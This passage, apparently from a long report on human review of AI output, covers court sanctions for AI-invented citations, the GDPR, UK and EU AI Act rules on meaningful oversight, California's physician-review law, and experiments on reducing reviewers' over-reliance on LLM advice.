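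Unlike the benefits reviewer, LoDuca and Schwartz had enough time, a way to check the citations, and the power to refuse. They had requested and received an extra month to respond. Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can look up a decision by its citation. He had searched for one of the cases, failed to find it, and kept quiet about that. LoDuca could have declined to sign. LexBlog argues that the real issue in *Mata* was the human reviewer's failure, and in this case that seems fair.

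According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, the two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them. Castel punished them largely for what they did after the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the two had owned up then. Instead they submitted what they said were copies of the decisions.

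The database held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of about five a day. Vaquill, a legal-data company, analysed the October version and found that 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

Many of these entries record a warning and no penalty. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' entries and a sum of money in 158. The sums, which include fines and the other side's legal fees, had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Nobody knows how many filings written with AI contain errors that no court noticed, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the database.

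### Who pays

The lawyer who signs a filing is the most exposed, and courts seldom let them shift the blame to subordinates. In a federal case in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer admitted wrongful reliance and fired her firm's junior attorney, but the judge still ordered her to pay $4,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). In the Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer blamed a paralegal's check for the false citations in his own brief. Judge Will replied that lawyers can't meet their duty to the court by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

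Courts sometimes make allowances for a lack of time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute. He also took responsibility for its errors, which may have helped him just as much.

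By default, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are "exceptional circumstances". In *Leiske*, Judge Will accepted the firm's safeguards as exceptional circumstances and ordered the lawyer, Richard Rollo, to pay $2,500 himself. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and that more than 200 employees had completed training on AI ethics. Rollo had some power as a reviewer. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and when the other side reported the false quotations, he filed a "corrected" brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

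The outcome was reasonable for Rollo, but the same reasoning would be dangerous elsewhere. The benefits office could also write a policy that requires careful review, train everyone in it, and still hand out 40 letters every morning. If the policy alone protected the office, the reviewer would become the crumple zone that Elish describes.

The company that made the tool doesn't pay in these cases. The Delaware rule lets the court hold a lawyer, a law firm or a party accountable, but it doesn't cover software companies. Courts often don't establish which tool was involved. Vaquill found one named in only 117 of the 587 entries for lawyers. That fits Elish's picture of technology not being blamed, though a simpler explanation is that a lawyer has to check a citation wherever it came from.

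### Why court filings are an unusual case

Anyone can check whether a cited case exists, usually within a couple of minutes, so a brief with 20 citations would take about 40 minutes. By signing the brief, the lawyer also certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, so the duty to check is clearly theirs.

Court filings are also read by the opposing side, which has a reason to look for mistakes. In both *Mata* and *Leiske*, the other side found the false citations. Courts increasingly expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. The ABA Journal describes a Minneapolis case in which the court called it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't done so, although it didn't sanction him. Nobody has the job of challenging a benefits letter or a drafted reply to a patient, so a reviewer's mistake there may never be found, or may be found only after it has hurt someone.

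Some checks take a lot of work even in court. The cases in Rollo's brief were real, but the brief misdescribed them, and finding that out requires reading the decisions. If models invent fewer cases and misread more real ones, checking will take lawyers more work, closer to what other reviewers face.

People who represent themselves are already in a weaker position, because they may not know that chatbots invent cases or where to look up a case. They chose to file the document, but they are much less likely than Schwartz to meet the knowledge condition.

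### Deloitte's refund

An organisation can also take the blame. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a report on automated penalties in the welfare system. The report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and cited academic papers that didn't exist. Deloitte disclosed in the revised version that it had used a language model in writing the report. It confirmed that some references were wrong, but did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors.

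Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, drew attention to the errors after the government had published the report, so both Deloitte and the department that commissioned it had missed them. The government got back the last instalment of the fee, and the department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

Deloitte's refund is fairer in one respect than fining a reviewer, because Deloitte chose the tool and controlled the staffing and the schedule. But a refund can settle a dispute with a customer without establishing how the review failed, including whether anyone at Deloitte was assigned to check the references and had time to do it. Will ordered Rollo to state who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether a lawyer had checked the cited text. She also asked the firm for its AI policies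 and training plans. Other firms can learn more from such answers than from a refund.

### The people affected by the decision

Fining a lawyer doesn't repair the client's case. Fortune (2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed a family's appeal because of their lawyer's fake citations and barred the lawyer from filing there again unless another lawyer signs off. In New Mexico, a lawyer used ChatGPT in a client's murder appeal, and it invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Neither client was in a position to supervise the review.

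People affected by a decision usually learn little about what the reviewer did. The statement "A member of staff has reviewed this decision" is true whether that person spent 30 seconds or an hour on it. Even a fuller notice can mislead. Ochsner Health tells patients in a footer that their clinician edited and approved the message, which is partly false if the clinician approved a draft unchanged.

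A nominal reviewer can make an appeal harder. Suppose a benefits office sends a letter refusing a claim, and the claimant believes that the office's model misread her medical records. If the letter had been fully automatic, the office would have to defend the model. Because a person approved it, the office can present the refusal as that person's judgement, and the claimant has to show that a trained official was unreasonable. She can't see other claimants' letters, so she can't show that the model makes the same mistake with everybody. In some legal systems she may also lose rights that apply only to fully automated decisions.

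The appeal officer may also be misled, because when the model and a reviewer agree, it looks like two independent opinions. A reviewer who catches a third of errors adds only a little assurance, and one who had no time to open the file adds almost none. If the officer asks for the reviewer's reasons, the reviewer may have none beyond the model's explanation.

A real reviewer helps the claimant because she can phone someone who can look at the missing page and reverse the decision without a formal appeal. Telling her what the reviewer saw, how long they took, and whether they could change the outcome would help her judge whether she had a real reviewer.

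No one knows how often nominal review blocks a good appeal. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for LLMs and found that the governance literature measures neither oversight nor redress. Studies often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the outputs, what evidence the reviewers see, or what authority they have to overrule the model.

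### Does liability make people check?

Defenders of personal liability reasonably reply that someone who may be fined for an error has a reason to look for it, and that if nobody is accountable for the output, nobody may check it. A professional who signs the work has also accepted a duty to check it, in return for status and pay. On this view, calling the lawyer a scapegoat excuses negligence.

The reply is mostly right for lawyers, because a lawyer who is short of time can take fewer cases or stop using the tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware acknowledged that one lawyer had used language models to ease the workload at his small firm, but held that he still had to follow every professional rule. Punishing people for how they respond to a discovered error is also fair, because they control that response even if the original mistake was understandable. Vaquill quotes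 a federal appeals court as saying it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty than $2,500 if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

It is less clear that the threat of punishment prevents errors. The number of lawyers in Charlotin's database has grown very quickly since *Mata*, but lawyers' use of AI has grown too, and there might have been far more cases without the fines. Fear of a penalty also works only on people who suspect something may be wrong, and Schwartz testified that he "never thought it could be made up". Rollo led internal AI training, so he presumably knew the risk, but he still filed without checking the citations himself.

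The reply fails in the benefits office because even a reviewer terrified of being fined can check only eight files after reading the letters. They might reject more letters to protect themselves, which would delay sound decisions as well as bad ones, or spend their time on whatever an auditor is most likely to notice. They also accepted the duty only in the sense that it came with the job.

Personal liability is therefore fair when the reviewer has the time and means to check, knows what kind of error to look for, and can refuse to approve without being penalized. It will probably be useful only if errors also come to light often enough to make the threat credible. When an employer controls those conditions, it should be liable too, because a fine might persuade it to give a reviewer ten letters instead of 40. Holding the employer liable needn't excuse a careless reviewer. Castel held the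 lawyers and their firm jointly responsible, and a court could do the same with a benefits office and its reviewers by asking how many minutes the office's policy allowed for each file.

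## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Lawmakers and regulators have used loose words for human review, such as "meaningful", "effective" and "competent", and neither EU nor UK law sets a minimum time that a benefits office must allow for each file. In data protection law, those words help to settle whether a person really took part in a decision, because the people affected have extra rights when nobody did. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. In California, only clinicians may refuse medical care as unnecessary.

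### When a click is not a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally have such an effect. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

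Regulators don't accept that an organisation can avoid these rules by having a clerk press "approve" at the end of an automated process. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that Article 22 also covers decisions that a person "rubber-stamped", and that reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. According to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*, European and UK regulators expect a reviewer to check the recommendation actively, consider all the available data and weigh other relevant factors. Under the European guidelines, the reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

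In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-reference agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was poor.

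The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and the agency would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't taken. By the same reasoning, a company that sells LLM-written assessments of loan applicants could be taking decisions about them, even if a bank employee signs every refusal. The court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score to meet this test. Following it in "almost all cases" was enough, but a lender that did so 80% of the time would be harder to classify.

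### The UK's "meaningful" involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

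Parliament thus wrote the objection to token review into the statute, but it also made automation easier. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rule is stricter for sensitive data such as health records, where the organisation needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision.

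The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can decide by regulation whether particular arrangements qualify. For now, the most detailed help comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from hiring. A manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers before hiring them, and rejects another with a click because an automated process gave them a low score. Only the decision to hire involved a person meaningfully. An employer therefore can't defend its rejections by showing that it hired carefully.

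Many organisations seem not to realise that their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

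The 2025 Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An official who accepted every output unread would pass that test, but would fail the one for everyone else, which requires human involvement to be "meaningful".

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies different duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

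- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

These duties concern what a reviewer is able to do, and a reviewer can formally meet all of them and still miss most errors. Training in how to evaluate a model's output didn't fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from its bad suggestions. A requirement to stay aware of automation bias is also weaker than a requirement to resist it. In the hiring experiment, participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor still followed them to a large extent.

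Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only high-risk use for which Article 14 requires a second reviewer. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers reviewers' skills, although Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop* says the Act is silent on them. The paper is right that the Act doesn't address reviewers' attention or motivation. The Act doesn't mention time either, though a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of "necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell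 people when the system helps make decisions about them. If the logs record when a reviewer opened and approved each case, they could show how long each review took.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. The package took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service before the duties apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

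The delay was partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) objects that the Act demands a competent person in the loop while "nobody says how exactly to do that", which is a fair description for now.

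### Which uses of an LLM are high-risk?

The Act lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Whether a system falls under one of these uses depends on the purpose its provider intends. The list includes ranking job applicants, but not drafting advice on washing your hair after cataract surgery, ordinary coding, or a lawyer's legal research. Medical software can also be high-risk under the separate rules for regulated products.

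The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the EU's list of high-risk uses. A provider can claim an exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves work a person has already completed, or detects departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

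The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, shows where the line runs in a benefits office.

| What the system does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags applications for a person to investigate for fraud | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk |
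| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt |
| Translates an application | Exempt |
| Suggests which official should handle an application | Not on the list |

The exemption for summaries depends on the case handler going back to the reports. If they read only the summary, something the model left out can change the outcome of the claim, and omissions are among the errors that reviewers find hardest to notice. The provider assesses for itself whether its system is exempt, so it may be relying on careful review by case handlers whose work it has never seen.

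Whether a system is high-risk also depends on the order of work. An LLM that makes a caseworker's written decision clearer can be exempt, but one that writes the decision for the caseworker to make clearer is high-risk. A model that checks a caseworker's finished decision can be exempt if it only points out errors and contradictions, but not if it proposes a substantially different decision.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Under draft guidelines published in May 2026, the European Commission would treat a chatbot as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Under the same guidelines, an office that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for deciding benefits can take on the provider's duties. The guidelines won't be binding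 even when final, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### California's rule for health insurers

US law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states require a human decision in particular fields. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has been in force since 1 January 2025. It allows health insurers to use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

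The law still lets insurers use software to approve requests, so it concentrates human effort on the decisions most likely to hurt a patient. It doesn't cover everyone with insurance in California, because many large employers fund their own health plans and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

A medical licence doesn't guarantee a careful review. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, using a system that let them spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. SB 1120 would forbid a doctor to deny care as medically unnecessary in that way, because nobody can consider a patient's history in a second. But like the European laws, it sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to argue about what counts as a real review.

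### A caseworker who approves 98% of drafts

Suppose an LLM at a benefits office reads each claimant's file and drafts a decision to grant or refuse sickness benefit. In a month, a caseworker receives 1,000 drafts, approves 980 in under a minute each and changes 20.

The approval rate alone proves little. If 20 drafts were wrong and the caseworker corrected exactly those, the review was perfect, but if 100 were wrong, the caseworker caught at most a fifth of them. The time spent on each draft is stronger evidence of inadequate review, because nobody can check a draft against a long medical file in under a minute, though a few claims may be simple enough to check that quickly. The office could find out whether the caseworker missed errors by having someone recheck a sample of the approved drafts against the full files.

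Under the GDPR, most of the 980 approvals would probably count as solely automated, since the caseworker seems to apply the model's recommendation routinely. The SCHUFA ruling supports this reading, because the judges looked at what determined the outcome in practice. However, SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas the benefits office runs both the model and the review, so a claimant at least knows whom to ask. If Article 22 applies, the office needs a law that authorises automated decisions and protects claimants. Because the files contain health data, it also needs either explicit consent or a law based on a substantial public interest. Without these, even correct decisions would be unlawful.

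In the UK, the caseworker could pass the test on the 20 changed drafts and fail it on most of the others. The stricter rule for health data would then apply. If the office handled a benefit that involved no sensitive data, it could admit that it automates the decisions and give claimants the required safeguards. That would remove one reason to employ a token reviewer, since the office would no longer have to pretend that a person decided. But claimants would have to find the mistakes themselves and complain.

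The AI Act would treat the system as high-risk with or without the caseworker, because it recommends whether to grant a benefit. Yet this office might find the Act's oversight duties easier to satisfy than the GDPR test, which depends on what the caseworker actually did. Giving a caseworker a "reject" button, training on automation bias and formal permission to overrule the model meets much of the Act's wording, even if the caseworker spends only a minute on each case. The best argument against the office would be that it failed to provide the "necessary support", or that its caseworkers have no real authority if it penalises them for slowing down.

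If the caseworker worked for a Californian health insurer, they would need a clinical licence to approve any draft that refused treatment as medically unnecessary.

### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Yet having a reviewer makes a tool look safe, so an agency can adopt one it would otherwise have had to defend. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the output. On this argument, an oversight rule can be worse than none, because it takes away the pressure to ask whether the government should use the tool at all.

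Green's evidence comes mainly from older tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. His claim that people can't perform oversight is a little too strong for LLMs, since reviewers of patient messages and code caught some of the planted errors, though far too few to make a bad tool safe. Better models may not solve the problem either. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust accurate systems more, which makes them less likely to notice when those systems fail.

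The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, since nobody knows which tools agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have promised human review. Article 22 of the GDPR gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do, because adding a person can take a decision outside the rule altogether. The AI Act gives them less of a reason, since a provider can't escape its high-risk rules just by adding a person.

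Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The benefits office, for example, might test its caseworkers by giving them drafts containing planted errors, at their normal workload. If they caught only a fifth of the errors, the office could no longer cite their review as a safeguard. It would have to show that the drafts were accurate enough without review, or not use the system.

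This would be slower and more expensive than writing "a person reviews every decision" into a policy. The evidence could also go out of date each time the provider updated the model, and claimants might wait longer for decisions while officials debated. Requiring the evidence may also hold AI-assisted work to a stricter standard, because caseworkers make mistakes without AI and nobody asks them to prove their catch rate first. An office could address this by testing caseworkers both with and without the tool.

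Defenders of oversight duties reply that nobody meant the reviewer to be the only protection. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that human oversight isn't a catch-all for managing risk. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after providers have met the Act's other requirements, including standards for accuracy and data quality. On this view, someone must be able to stop a faulty system or reverse a bad decision, and a law that dropped the duty because reviewers are fallible would leave claimants with no person to contact. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't justify assuming that the person provides any particular level of protection.

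Oversight duties can also push companies to design better systems. Because Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, a regulator could treat reviewers' failure to catch planted errors as evidence that the product is defective rather than that the reviewers were careless. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions on that assumption, with checks on the overseers.

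That position is closer to Green's than it first appears, since Green objects to assuming that oversight works, not to having people involved. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The European standards bodies haven't finished most of the standards for high-risk systems, so they could still ask providers to test reviewers at a realistic workload and publish the results.

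## Which ways of organising review work better?

If a benefits office found that its caseworkers caught only a fifth of planted errors, it could change when they see the model's answer, what warnings come with it, whether they learn of their mistakes, which cases they get and what they check. It could also change their working conditions. Researchers have tested some of these changes but only proposed others.

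A useful remedy for over-reliance helps people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures with advice from an LLM. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights where the model was uncertain, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad.

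### Answering before the model does

The best-known remedy is cognitive forcing, which often means recording one's own answer before seeing the model's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

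When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given cognitive forcing and 49% for people without AI. But across all the questions, the two groups with AI did about equally well (56% and 57%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, forcing must have lowered accuracy by roughly five points on the questions where the AI was right. People tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from forcing.

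A newer experiment is more encouraging. In Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers in China worked through 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of which were misleading. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement. Participants had to choose both a plan and the reason for it. With misleading advice, those who answered before seeing the advice got 53.5% right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it first. With good advice, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

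How much this helps depends on how often the model is wrong. If the one-point loss under good advice is real, answering first has a net benefit only when more than about 6% of the recommendations are misleading. The study was too small to rule out a loss several times larger.

Other tests found no clear overall benefit from delaying or withholding the AI's advice. Answering first made no difference overall in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, and in Everett and colleagues' trial the clinicians who saw the model's analysis first did at least as well as those who answered first. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Showing advice only on request, or only when the person had already disagreed with the AI, did not significantly improve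 overall accuracy over showing it at once. The disagreement rule also cannot catch mistakes that the person and the AI share. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had made the same mistake, so no alert appeared.

Forcing may work even less well on text. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people used an LLM's drafts to help them answer staff questions from a company document. Prompts to read the document, highlight passages or write an answer first improved the answers in general but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. Some people wrote a correct answer and then pasted the model's text after it, even when the two conflicted, which they could not have done in a task like judging faces, where people have to choose one answer.

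*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) proposes that answering first helps people consider alternatives before the AI's answer dominates their thinking, which could explain the mixed results. The paper therefore suggests that people also write down at least one plausible alternative. This explanation fits the teachers, who had to work out a reason, better than the doctors who had only labelled a sound "normal" or "abnormal". Nobody has yet tested it directly.

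Writing a reply took the eye surgeons in India nearly twice as long as reviewing a draft, so a surgeon who wrote a full reply before opening the draft would save no time. Noting only the main judgement, such as "two weeks", would take a few seconds and still give the surgeon something to compare with the draft.

### Warning lights

A tool can warn reviewers about the items most likely to be wrong, instead of slowing them down on every item. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 physicians with AI training, who diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the suggestions. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each suggestion. They scored 7.6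 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This gain is an average over all six cases, so if it came entirely from the three flawed ones, scores on those rose by about 15 points. The result is among the best for any remedy tested on doctors using an LLM, though the true effect could be quite small. The trial introduced the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped.

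The light came from three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which each rated their confidence in the suggestion. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If two models give a wrong suggestion 95% and the third gives it 50%, the average is 80% and the light is red. If the third model makes the same mistake and also gives it 95%, the light is orange, as it would be for many sound suggestions.

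The light depends on at least one model detecting the problem. Suppose there are 100 wrong suggestions and each of the three models misses 30. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only about 3 of the same suggestions. If they all miss the same 30, the second and third models add nothing.

A reassuring light can do harm when the models miss the same errors. In an invented example, a reviewer catches a third of errors when there are no lights. With lights, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors that are flagged and 10% of those that aren't. The reviewer then catches about 58 of the 100 errors if the models are independent, and 45 if they have identical blind spots. But if the models all overlooked the same 70 errors, the reviewer would catch only 25, fewer than with no lights. In this example, the lights help only if they flag at least 47% of the errors.

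The trial probably made the models' task easier than it would be in a hospital. GPT-5.1 was rating suggestions from its own product, but the researchers had planted the errors. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would have produced the wrong suggestions itself, so it would be more likely to approve them. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' tests, in which medical plans improved more when models from different companies checked each other. A hospital could measure the problem by counting how often the light is green or orange on the adviser's real mistakes.

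People can also stop responding to warnings they see too often. Chappidi and colleagues mention "alert fatigue" among physicians as one way such interruptions can backfire. A more modest signal would point to something the reviewer can check. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to highlight contradictions in an answer, but they have not tested this.

### Telling reviewers what they missed

Most reviewers never learn which errors they let through. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that experiments usually lack this feedback too, so their results understate how well people could work with AI. They re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis, which had found that people with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Only ten included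 conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. A typical experiment had a single session, about 30 cases and no practice.

With feedback, the human-AI combination slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without feedback it did slightly worse (g = −0.17). The gap was much wider when the AI also gave explanations (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This makes sense, because an explanation is more useful to someone who has seen which kinds of explanation turn out to be wrong.

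The evidence on feedback is still weak. The figure of 0.30 is based on only 24 results, and the true value could plausibly be below zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also improved after feedback, but the study had no comparison group.

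Reviewers don't always learn from feedback. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggled to learn from patients' outcomes when the outcomes contradicted an AI's suggestions. The researchers had not told the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and may be right that the physicians assumed it had been.

Useful feedback also has to be quick, accurate and complete, and most offices don't have feedback like that. A doctor who approves a wrong reply may find out only if the patient complains, weeks later. The easiest substitute is probably to have an experienced colleague recheck a small random sample of drafts and go through the mistakes with the reviewer. The sample should include rejected drafts as well as approved ones, or the reviewer will learn only to reject more.

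### Sending people only part of the work

If people can't check everything carefully, an organisation could ask them only about the parts where their judgement adds most. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which parts those are. In their example, an LLM scores a scientific paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a person then judges only a few of them. In the simplest version of the rule, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

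*b*² × *v*

Here *v* is how much people's scores on that aspect vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict, and *b* is how strongly that unpredicted variation affects the overall verdict. Suppose an editor has time to ask about two of these four aspects (the numbers are invented).

| Aspect | *b* | *v* | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | 3 | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Originality | 2 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
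| Clarity | 3 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Ethics | 4 | 0.001 | 0.016 |

The editor should ask human reviewers about evidence and originality. The AI might score every paper's clarity far too high, but if it ranks papers in the same order as people do, the editor can correct its scores without asking anyone. An editor who chose what to ask about by importance alone would have started with ethics, where people's scores hardly vary.

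Tan and colleagues applied the rule to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and tried to predict reviewers' average score for each paper. Predictions based on GPT-5-mini's scores alone were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Predictions based on people's judgements of all ten aspects, without AI, were off by 0.481. Combining the AI's scores with three human judgements did about as well, at 0.475. Asking people about the aspects where they seemed most likely to disagree with the AI worked worse.

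The rule always chose the same three aspects: evidence, originality and significance. A fixed list that the researchers had drawn up for comparison contained the same three, so the rule did no better than a sensible guess. Nobody reviewed any papers for the study. An LLM extracted the "human" judgements from old reviews, and the target was the score from those same reviews, which probably inflates the results. Tan and colleagues do not claim that the method saves time, since a reviewer must still read the paper before judging any part of it.

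The rule never led to a question about ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. Any rule based on how much scores usually vary will give low priority to a rare but serious problem. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that a person always judge such matters, and that people fully review a random sample of cases to catch what the rule misses. A clinic that let some drafts go out unread would need both safeguards. For example, a doctor might read every message that mentions chest pain and a random sample of the drafts that seem routine.

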